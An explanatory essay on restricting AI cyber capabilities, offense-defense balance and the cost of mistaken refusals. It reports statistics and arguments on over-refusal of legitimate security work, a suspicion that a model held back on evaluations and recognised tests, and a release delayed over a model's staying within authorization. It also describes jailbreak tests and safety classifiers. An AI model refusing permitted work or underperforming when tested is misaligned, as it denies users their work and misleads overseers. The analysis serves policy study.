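# AI Cyber Capabilities in Attack and Defense, and the Cost of Over-Restriction

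## What is being restricted, and what counts as a false positive?

Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorized use. It consists largely of finding weaknesses before an intruder does, repairing them, and cleaning up after intrusions that succeed. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of this work. They read source code, write and run test programs, and operate other software for hours without human input. The same abilities can help someone break into a hospital's network, so the companies that build the strongest models limit what those models will do in cybersecurity and who may use them for it.

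Safeguards sometimes block people who mean no harm, and developers sometimes withhold models that would have given criminals very little help. Judging how much is lost in these cases requires a few terms from computer security and a clear sense of what "restricting" a model means.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented example, a few volunteers maintain a free software library that opens medical images, and several manufacturers have built it into the servers where hospitals store scans. The library reads an image's width and height from the start of the file, multiplies them, and reserves that many bytes of memory, one for each grey pixel. It uses 32-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 4,294,967,296. If the file gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537, the true product is 4,295,032,832, but the library computes 65,536. It reserves that many bytes and then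 copies in all the pixel data in the file. Everything after the first 65,536 bytes overwrites memory that other parts of the program are using.

Such a flaw is a vulnerability, meaning a fault in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A security researcher finds it by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program millions of malformed inputs and noting which ones crash it. She traces the crash back to the multiplication, then works out what an outsider could do with it. Whoever sends the file controls what the surplus data contains and how far it reaches, and may be able to overwrite an address that the program uses later, so that the server runs the sender's commands. She builds a file that does this on her own test machine. The file is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect.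 Operating systems have defenses that make exploits harder to build, and this step can take her longer than all the earlier ones combined.

As long as no fix exists, the flaw is a zero-day. She reports it privately to the volunteers and attaches the exploit, because maintainers with a pile of crash reports tend to start with the ones that include proof. The volunteers write a patch, a line or two that multiplies in 64 bits and rejects absurd sizes, and publish a new version. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that it is public and has a fix that many systems have not installed. Publication helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Meanwhile, the manufacturers have to test the update, and each hospital has to find a night when it can switch the server off. The patch lag is the time from when a vulnerability is discovered to when its fix is installed on the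 systems at risk.

One of the hospitals hires a firm for a penetration test, which is an attack authorized by the owner. The testers fire the exploit at the image server to see whether the patch is installed and, if not, how far they can get. At another hospital, a criminal sends the malicious file first. Its staff begin incident response, which means working out what the intruder did, shutting him out and restoring the systems. To learn which machines he reached, they have to analyze his exploit.

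Security researchers, testers, incident responders and criminals all want to know where a program is flawed, whether an outsider can reach the flaw, and what they could gain by exploiting it. Defenders pay for this information. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI анонсировала GPT-6.2 Cyber и выделяет $25 млн на киберзащиту* (2026), OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division plan to link their security tools so that customers can learn which of their flaws an attacker could actually reach, given the network's routes and access rights, which would also be useful to an intruder.

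The programming teacher O'Shei (2026) goes further in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, claiming that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. This is an overstatement, because in the example a fuzzer found the crash with no reasoning, and the volunteers could have repaired the multiplication without seeing an exploit. The overlap is in explaining the crash and judging how serious it is. At that stage, a request to a model ("why does this file crash the library, and could the crash give someone control?") reads the same whoever types it. The four people differ in whether they have permission and in what they do next, and neither is visible in the request.

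### The forms a restriction takes

The restriction closest to the model is a trained refusal, a tendency stored in the model's parameters after the developer rewards it during training for declining certain requests. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that its flagship GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests on its own prompts, and they don't measure how many harmless requests the model also refuses.

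Simply answering or refusing works badly in this field. In its 2025 account of GPT-5, OpenAI noted that a model can often answer a question about biology or cybersecurity safely in general terms when a detailed answer would help an attacker. It therefore began training the model on the safety of its answer instead of on classifying the asker's intent. For the invented flaw, a model trained this way might explain the faulty multiplication and propose the fix but leave out a working exploit. Restrictions can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve attack or defense when they come from people it has flagged as potentially high risk.

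A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests and outputs and blocks or reroutes those it scores as risky. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes a version that OpenAI added with GPT-5.6. It reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes, and when their pattern points to harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs. Rerouted requests go to a weaker model, so the user gets a poorer answer. Developers usually set the threshold low enough to catch a band of probably harmless requests too, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones pass. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run at home, don't come with this protection because the classifier runs on the developer's servers.

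Unlike classifiers, which screen requests, trusted access screens users. The developer checks who somebody is and what they may lawfully test, then gives them a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has a Blue tier and a Red tier, and Red includes the models trained specially for security work. The Next Web reported an internal OpenAI measure of how often a model completes advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, so Blue access made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Red, completed 95.0%. In *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026), OpenAI says it trained that model's successor, also limited to Daybreak members, to find and validate exploitable flaws while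 staying within the scope that researchers set. Under OpenAI's safety documentation for its November models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, trusted access covers only the approved domain and use, and restrictions on the highest-risk help stay in force.

A developer can also delay a release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI's stated reason was the model's own conduct, in particular whether it stayed within its authorization. So a delay can keep a strong model from defenders for reasons other than concern about misuse by users.

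Finally, governments can order a developer to withhold a model or limit who receives it. If such an order is mistaken, the developer cannot lift it alone, as it could its own restrictions. Company and government restrictions can also be combined. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was at first released only to 20 government-approved partners in June 2026. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation from the American scientific advisory bodies, groups controlled access, limits on distribution and export controls on AI hardware together. It concludes that these measures may gain time but are unlikely to last because the technology spreads too quickly.

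### Mistaken designations and mistaken refusals

Some of these measures follow from a decision about a whole model, and others from a decision about a single request. A designation is a decision by a developer or government that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which triggers restrictions. For example, OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical", one level up. Both kinds of decision can restrict too much or too little.

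| Decision about | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Mistaken designation: a developer or government restricts a model that would have added little to attackers' abilities | Missed designation: a model that adds a great deal to them goes out unrestricted |
| A request | Mistaken refusal: a safeguard blocks or downgrades legitimate work | Missed misuse: a safeguard lets an attacker's request through |

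Whether a designation is mistaken depends on uplift, which is what a model lets a person do beyond what they could do with existing tools. If a model finds the image flaw in an hour but a free fuzzer finds it overnight, the model saves a criminal only a few hours. The designation could therefore be mistaken even if it describes the model's abilities accurately.

Mistaken designations are also hard to spot afterwards. Once a developer has restricted a model, nobody observes what attackers would have done with it, and a year with few attacks could mean that the restriction worked or that it was unnecessary. When a refusal is mistaken, the person whose work it stopped knows and can complain, but the developer often cannot tell whether the complaint is honest.

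The share of refusals that are mistaken depends on how rare attackers are among the users. Suppose a service receives a million cybersecurity requests, 1,000 of them from attackers, and its classifier blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 95% of what it blocks is legitimate. When attackers are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can refuse mostly legitimate requests. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 950 requests would have done and how much the legitimate users lost from the 19,980 refusals.

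In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, with stricter default limits on high-risk cyber requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company acknowledges that the limits hold back some legitimate vulnerability research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra on cybersecurity tasks it permits. The article attributes the change to the models' skill at attack. The passage that thezvi quotes gives another reason, which is that OpenAI moved the refusal boundary after seeing that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well. On that account, honest users lost some help because the models were easier to trick, which can happen whether or not the designation is right.

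A correct designation can therefore still cause thousands of mistaken refusals, which may be worth accepting for the attacks they prevent. If the designation is mistaken, the same refusals prevent almost no attacks.

### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Showing that a model cannot do something harmful takes much more evidence than showing that it can. One success proves that the model has the ability, at least under the test's conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in its hardest tier. Both models may be unable to solve them. But a model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would still fail twelve independent attempts in a row about 7% of the time (0.8¹²), and an attacker can make more attempts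 than a tester.

Two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated company network used by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models. AISI called the finding "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model might each have improved the result. Models may also behave differently under test, and if they can hold back, their failures are weaker evidence that they lack a capability. OpenAI's documentation reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing an evaluation than its predecessor did. Based on mixed results, thezvi suspects that it held back on some biology tests.

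Ruling a model in as dangerous is also uncertain, because ability in a test may not lead to harm in the world. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority, warned against taking the same result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or slip past a capable security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Whether a designation is mistaken depends on this uplift, so the test provides strong evidence of capability but can't show whether the designation is right.

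When a test of a model is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe before releasing it, the model is restricted, and mistaken designations accumulate. If whoever wants the restriction must first show that the model is dangerous, the model is released, and missed designations accumulate. A rule's evidential bar is the strength of evidence it requires before anyone restricts a model. The choice of bar decides many cases in cybersecurity because, as the National Academies note, no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities.

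### The strongest models in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of its simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, had failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that it had disabled the models' safeguards. The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than the testers intended. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts in OpenAI's own test on flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

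## Which cyber tasks help attackers, and which help defenders?

Restricting a model takes its help away from both criminals and defenders, but how much each side loses depends on the task. Attackers have much more use for a capable model in some cybersecurity tasks, and defenders do in others. Comparing the two sides requires a concept that scholars of war developed before anyone applied it to computers.

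### From forts to networks

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) asked why states that only want to be left in peace still end up in arms races. An army that protects one country can usually invade the next, so the neighbor arms as well. How bad this gets depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which Jervis described as whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

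It also depends on whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of forts can't occupy a neighbor's land, so building one alarms the neighbor much less than buying tanks. Jervis recounts how diplomats tried to use this distinction in the years between the world wars. In 1933 President Roosevelt proposed that all nations give up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, and negotiators spent much of their time trying to work out which weapons those were. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there were clear cases on either side even if nobody could draw a fine line between them. AI companies face the same problem when they sort cyber requests into permitted and forbidden ones.

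*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) argues that the belief that attackers have the easier job in cyberspace rests on neither a clear concept nor a measurement. Most people believe this because an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to close them all. Slayton proposed comparing the benefit of an attack minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost, for one kind of operation between particular opponents.

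A hypothetical example shows why both cost and benefit matter. Suppose a break-in at a clinic would earn a criminal $50,000 but cost him $60,000 in labor, so he leaves the clinic alone. An AI model then halves his labor cost and saves the clinic $100,000 a year in security work. The clinic has saved more than the criminal has. But unless it spends some of the savings on better defenses, he now has a reason to attack, since he would make a $20,000 profit.

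Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and that she attributes to the United States and Israel. By her estimate, it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. The expensive part was learning how the plant's engineers ran the centrifuges, because people rarely write such knowledge down. Even so, both sides valued the program so highly that their spending on attack and defense looked worthwhile to them. Stealing a customer database requires no such knowledge, so a single verdict on whether cyberspace favors attackers or defenders would have to average over very different operations.

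Whether a task helps attackers or defenders depends partly on what "advantage" means. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists as possible measures money spent, damage done, stability between states, power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that a single AI system can favor offense in one application and defense in another.

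### Eight tasks

**Finding vulnerabilities.** Software makers, independent researchers, spies and criminals all look for vulnerabilities. A program's maker has the full source code and the right to change it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it, but an intruder may need only one flaw. Which advantage matters more depends on how many flaws there are, how often attackers and defenders find the same ones, and whether they can be fixed. Lohn worries that finding hardware flaws faster mostly helps attackers, because those flaws often have no easy patch.

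AI can also overwhelm defenders with false findings. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a model can write a plausible but wrong bug report in seconds, which human experts then spend hours or days checking. Volunteers who maintain a library have to look at whatever strangers send them, while a criminal can choose which leads to follow. Overall, AI that finds flaws probably favors defenders where somebody maintains the software and customers install the updates, and favors attackers elsewhere.

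Writing exploits helps attackers more than defenders. An intruder who hasn't stolen a password usually needs an exploit to get in, whereas defenders can often repair a flaw without one and use exploits mostly to decide which flaws to fix first. A company with 5,000 known flaws, for example, can't fix them all in a month and wants to know which ones attackers could exploit on its own systems. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that only AI agents trained to attack can give defenders the scale they need against AI attackers. If that is right, defenders also have a strong need for exploits, but attackers may still need them more.

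**Reconnaissance** is the survey of a target's machines, software and staff before an attack. Much of it is already easy. Shodan, for example, scans the whole internet for exposed devices, and Lohn doubts that AI would improve much on such tools for picking easy victims. AI could matter more inside a network. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, saying that his people took the time to know a network better than its designers did. AI could help owners catch up by listing what they actually run. In specialized settings such as factory control systems, though, Lohn expects AI to help intruders more, because the staff already understand their plant. Attackers therefore have a modest edge in reconnaissance.

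**Writing malware**, or software built to do harm, has few legitimate uses. Security teams write harmless imitations to check that alarms go off and backups work, but they need far fewer of them than criminals need malware, and far less destructive ones. It is less clear how much AI adds. Self-spreading malware is almost as old as computer networks. Lohn describes a new possibility, malware that decides for itself what to do inside a network with no outside connection, where its operator can't send commands. But a capable model needs a lot of memory and computing power, which are hard to hide on somebody else's machine.

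**Evading detection** covers disguising malicious code, using the victim's own administrative tools, and erasing traces of the attack. According to an October 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), finding a flaw is seldom enough, because an attack usually takes several steps and each gives the defender another chance to notice. Intruders therefore need evasion every time, while hired testers need it only for the few engagements in which a client wants to know whether its monitoring works. AI detectors may give intruders a new opening, because carefully chosen inputs can fool them. Lohn adds that making such models more capable has historically also given attackers more ways to deceive them.

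**Log analysis** comes closest to Jervis's forts. Logs are the records that computers keep of connections, logins and running programs, and intruders mostly don't have the owner's logs. Lohn notes that organizations throw much of this data away because their staff cannot read it all, and that small ones have nobody on duty at night. AI can help with both problems. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, stresses the advantage of security companies that can train detection models on data from many clients. Somebody still has to decide whether an alert is real and whether to shut off a server that patients depend on, and the experts whom the National Academies consulted think this is harder to speed up than reading logs. Even so, defenders gain far more from log analysis than attackers do.

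**Reverse engineering** means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Whether it helps attackers or defenders depends on the program. Malware is mostly reverse engineered by incident responders, while criminals can reverse engineer a security update to find the flaw it fixes, then attack systems that haven't installed it. Either side can also search commercial software for new flaws this way. Lohn counts reverse engineering among the slow tasks that AI promises to speed up, which would help both sides.

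**Patching** almost exclusively helps defenders. In the AI cyber challenge run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But Lohn argues that the time spent writing a fix was seldom the main obstacle. Installing it takes longer, partly because a bad update can do damage, as when an update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. He therefore expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them.

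Attackers can also slip new flaws into code they offer as a patch, according to research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. Defending against such attacks cost about a thousand times as much as attempting them, and automated checks caught only around 62% of the attempts.

### Three assessments of the whole

Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that defenders have the edge and nine that attackers do. He added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict that other scholars had compiled. For each, he asked what would change if AI stayed at the level of error-prone assistants, became reliable enough to work alone, matched human experts or surpassed them. He arrived at 44 expected effects: 11 on the digital environment, 10 on hardening systems before an attack, 8 on live engagements, 4 on who can attack and whether investigators can identify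 them, and 11 on conflict between states.

Several of the effects could help either side. For example, AI may write safer or less safe code, and may make accidents more or less likely. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer. He calls his evaluations preliminary, and because one of the 44 effects could outweigh ten others, counting them doesn't show which side gains more. In the version published by CSET, his research center at Georgetown University, he writes that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the work that now overwhelms them and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. He considers that outcome "far from guaranteed".

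In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AI has on balance helped defenders so far, because it lets them monitor more of their systems and respond faster. He thinks this could reverse if AI can carry out a whole operation, from the first scan to the final damage, because that would remove the months of preparation that now make cyberattacks awkward for militaries to use. Unreliable AI also hurts defenders more, because they have to keep services running, while a reckless attacker can tolerate failures.

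His remaining argument is about inference costs, the price of the computing power needed to run a model. Older automated security tools needed little computing power, so defenders could run them everywhere. The strongest AI increasingly needs a lot, partly because it does better when it runs for longer. Suppose a thorough search for flaws costs $5,000 per program and a company uses 400 programs. Searching them all costs $2 million, and every new version needs another search. An attacker can spend $20,000 searching four programs and stop at the first useful flaw.

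The argument is strongest for code and settings that exist at only one company. When thousands of organizations share a program, one search and one fix can serve them all. Prices have also been low in at least one test, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's network cost $168, which a small hospital could afford.

Lohn expects defenders to have better models than attackers inside their own networks. Defenders can install powerful computers and give them as much data as they like, while an intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machine or send data out and risk being noticed. He and Withers can both be right, because an attacker who searches open-source code for flaws does so on his own computers, where control of the network gives the defender no advantage.

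The National Academies' experts expect attackers to gain in the near term and think defenders may gain in the longer term if investment and coordination last. They reason that AI can reduce reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and the deception of staff to fewer, quicker steps, while monitoring, checking alerts and installing patches take coordination between teams and systems, and haste can break things. Withers thinks AI's traditional role in security has favored defenders, but he shares the experts' worry about the newest general models. Lohn differs from them more clearly because he declines to give an overall forecast. His caution seems better supported, since there is no accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities and the National Academies' forecast is expert judgment.

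Few studies measure whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in contests where each team attacks the others' servers while protecting its own. When a defense counted only if the server also kept working, the agents' success at defending and at breaking in did not differ statistically significantly. This is evidence against the idea that attackers always win, but weaker evidence that the sides are equal, because a test can miss a real difference and the contestants worked under the same constraints, unlike a clinic and a ransomware gang. Counts of real attacks are also hard to interpret, because a rise in observed attacks could reflect AI assistance or better detection, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

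Researchers also disagree about which defenders benefit. Lohn expects AI to help small organizations more than large ones, since the large ones already have expert teams. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is more pessimistic about the companies it discusses, which depend on old software and have too few security staff. The disagreement is over whether defensive AI will work without skilled people to install it and act on what it finds. Lohn's hopes depend largely on systems that work without such people, and these companies cannot count on having those systems soon.

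### Anthropic's four categories

When it redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published the four categories that its safety classifiers use to sort cyber requests.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; disguising malware from antivirus software; tampering with logs; moving stolen data out; writing or debugging malware | Block all of it |
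| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; gaining higher privileges on a system; testing industrial control or payment systems; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; gathering public information about networks or people; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
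| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; log analysis; incident response; reverse engineering of malware | Allow it; any blocks are likely to be false positives |

The categories largely fit the comparison of the eight tasks. Log analysis and patching are benign, malware and evasion are prohibited, and exploits fall in between. Reconnaissance is an exception, because Anthropic puts scanning public systems in a group whose use it says "tends towards defense", while the National Academies list reconnaissance among the attackers' tasks that AI speeds up. Anthropic's choice is still reasonable, since anyone can scan the internet with existing tools, so refusing to help would stop few criminals.

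Anthropic's rule for vulnerability finding depends on what other models can do. If many models can find a flaw, attackers can find it too, so Anthropic wants defenders to use Fable 5 to find and fix it. If only Fable 5 can find it, Anthropic would rather nobody did, in case a jailbreak lets attackers use the ability. Defenders then lose help with the flaws they can't find by other means. The restriction is useful only while rival models lag behind, and once one catches up, Anthropic wants to allow Fable 5 to find the same flaw.

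### Do some capabilities help attackers far more?

Anthropic says the prohibited uses have in common that they offer "far more" to attackers and "much less" to defenders. It publishes no measurements to support this, but none seem necessary for ransomware, wipers (programs that destroy data) and sabotage of power plants. These are Simon's clear cases, and a security team can rehearse its response to them with a harmless imitation.

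The claim is weaker further down the list. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including defense evasion and data exfiltration (moving data out of its owner's control). It prohibits them anyway because they could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. This argument is separate from asymmetry, because a technique can be as useful to testers as to attackers and still do great damage when attackers use it.

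A single job can also include tasks from different categories. Anthropic lists red teaming, in which hired testers imitate a real intruder, as high-risk dual use that it might one day allow for people it trusts. But a realistic exercise usually needs disguised tools and a hidden channel for controlling them, and both are prohibited, so trusted testers would still lack help with parts of their work. Similarly, the classifiers should allow an analyst to reverse engineer malware but not to debug it, although she may have to repair a damaged sample before it will run in her laboratory.

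Defenders can gain more in total from a task even when each attacker gains far more than each defender, because there may be many more defenders. Suppose 1,000 testers and 10 criminals ask for help getting past antivirus software, and the help is worth twenty times as much to each criminal as to each tester. The testers together still gain five times as much as the criminals. The case for blocking the help therefore has to rest on the victims' losses, which can be many times what a criminal earns. Blocking also protects the victims only if the criminals can't get the same help elsewhere, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that attackers who run an open-weight model themselves can break its protections.

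## If both sides get the same tool, who gains?

Suppose a better tool for finding software flaws is unrestricted, reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, and works equally well for both. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that attackers would have the advantage at first, and that defenders would gain it later if the tool became good enough.

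### Half a wall

The argument starts from land warfare. A wall along half a country's border does little good because an invader can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. They think it plausible that France would have fared better in 1940 if it and Germany had both spent twice as much.

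In software, the flaws in a program take the place of the points along the border. An attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. "Defenders" here means everyone who wants the flaw fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear in the meantime, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found until none are left. Suppose a program has N flaws, and let A and D be the attackers' and defenders' effort, each measured by the number of flaws that side can expect to find. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the attackers can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero-days.

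With ten flaws and one unit of effort on each side, attackers find one flaw and there is a 10% chance that defenders have found it too, which leaves 0.9 zero-days on average. At five units each, attackers have 2.5 on average, and at nine units each they have 0.9 again. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs two units of effort against defenders who use five, but ten units against defenders who use nine.

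When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly adds to the flaws that only attackers know about. When both put in a great deal, defenders find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Giving both sides a better search tool has the same effect as both putting in more effort.

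The pattern depends especially on defenders being able to cover every point, and on that coverage stopping attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can cover every point, because interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way, so adding missiles on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker.

### One hundred flaws

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Garfinkel and Dafoe. A program has N = 100 flaws. Over some period, attackers as a group find each flaw with probability a, and defenders find it with probability d, independently of the attackers. On average, attackers alone then know of N × a × (1 − d) flaws, which is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula with effort written as a share of all flaws. The last column of the table uses a second formula, explained below, for when owners install only half of the fixes.

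| Attackers find | Defenders find | Flaws only attackers know | Flaws attackers can use if half of the fixes go uninstalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 47.5 |

Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of 100 flaws today, and a new AI model would let anyone who has it find 50%. If the developer releases it to everyone, the number of flaws that only attackers know rises from 9 to 25. A restriction that holds both sides at 10% keeps the number at 9. But if attackers get an equivalent model anyway and defenders don't, it rises to 45, which is worse than the 25 that would result from releasing the model to everyone.

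If restriction keeps defenders at 10%, attackers alone know of 90 × a flaws, where a is the share of flaws attackers find. That is fewer than the 25 under open release only while a is below a break-even point of about 28%. How far attackers actually escape restrictions is an empirical question. If a much stronger model would take both sides to 90%, open release leaves only nine flaws known to attackers alone, and the break-even point drops to 10%. Any leak that lifts attackers above 10% then makes restriction the worse choice. So if defenders fix everything they find, the case for restricting a search tool is weaker for a model that finds nearly all flaws than for one that finds half.

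A successful restriction also doesn't keep the number of flaws known only to attackers at nine forever. Suppose that every year each side has a 10% chance of finding any flaw it has missed. After six or seven years both have found about half of the flaws, and attackers alone know of 25, as they would after one year with the better tool. The number falls back to nine after about 22 years. The better tool moves both sides through the same rise and fall faster, so restricting it gives defenders more time, which is valuable if they use it to prepare. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula covers a single round of searching. They suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

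The number of flaws is also a crude measure of danger. An attacker who needs only one way in can do almost as much with nine flaws as with 25. If both sides find 90% of the flaws, the chance that defenders know every flaw the attackers know is less than one in ten thousand. That chance reaches one half only when both sides find more than 99%. Reducing the number matters more when an attacker has to combine several flaws or needs one in a particular component.

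### Fixes that nobody installs

The calculation so far treats every flaw that defenders find as harmless. Let u be the share of those flaws that remain unpatched on the systems at risk. Attackers can then use N × a × (1 − d(1 − u)) flaws. With both sides at 90% and u at one half, attackers can use 49.5 flaws, which more than cancels the defenders' gain.

Smaller delays also do a lot of damage. With both sides at 90%, the formula reduces to 9 + 81u, so leaving a fifth of the found flaws unpatched brings the number back to about 25, the highest point of the original curve. Once u reaches one half, the curve never falls, so every improvement in a shared tool helps attackers. The condition that covering a point stops attacks there fails when a defender has found a flaw but not yet closed it. In practice, u depends on patch lag, which varies between systems.

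Even this formula is too favorable to defenders. It assumes that attackers can use an unpatched flaw only if they found it themselves, but they can also learn of it from the published fix. This point is central to security specialist Eric Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If a researcher finds a flaw and keeps quiet, it does harm only if an attacker finds it too. If she reports it, attackers are certain to learn of it, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

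Rescorla turned this into a rule. Reporting a flaw reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if p × (private cost + public cost) is greater than the public cost, where p is the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw independently. The private cost comes from break-ins while only a few attackers know of the flaw, and the public cost comes from break-ins after everyone does. If the private cost is $1 million and the public cost is $4 million, p has to exceed 80%. Rescorla thought the public cost would usually be much larger than the private cost, because many machines stay vulnerable for months after a fix comes out.

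The same problem could undermine a policy of giving strong tools only to defenders. In the invented program, suppose vetted defenders find 90% of the flaws, attackers find 10%, and owners install half of the fixes. Attackers can use 5.5 flaws if they know only what they found themselves, but 46 if they also learn of each flaw from its published fix. That number falls as owners install the updates, but until then the defenders' discoveries give attackers more flaws to use.

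Defenders can avoid this problem by finding flaws before they ship the software, when attackers have nothing to break into. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* counts this head start as an advantage for defenders who use the latest tools. Rescorla also accepted that his rule changes if a company can fix a flaw without disclosing it, for example by including the fix in a routine release. However, attackers reportedly examine routine releases too.

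### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Defenders reach the favorable end of the curve only if their discoveries noticeably reduce the number of flaws left. People should find new flaws less often as a program runs out of them, so Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery in ICAT, a public vulnerability database run by the American standards agency NIST. He saw no reliable decline for the operating systems Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. If there is no decline, the supply of flaws is in effect unlimited, and two people will almost never find the same one.

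Rescorla then combined 1,391 flaws from many programs, deliberately ignoring biases that made them seem to run out faster. From this analysis, his paper gives the time to find half of the flaws as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. His fitted curve implies at most about a 22% chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year, and he considered even this an overestimate.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reached the opposite conclusion for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers actively look for flaws. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years through the code's change history to find when each was introduced. The starting version already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had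 been found by the end. Progress was slow, though, as half of the old flaws that were eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years.

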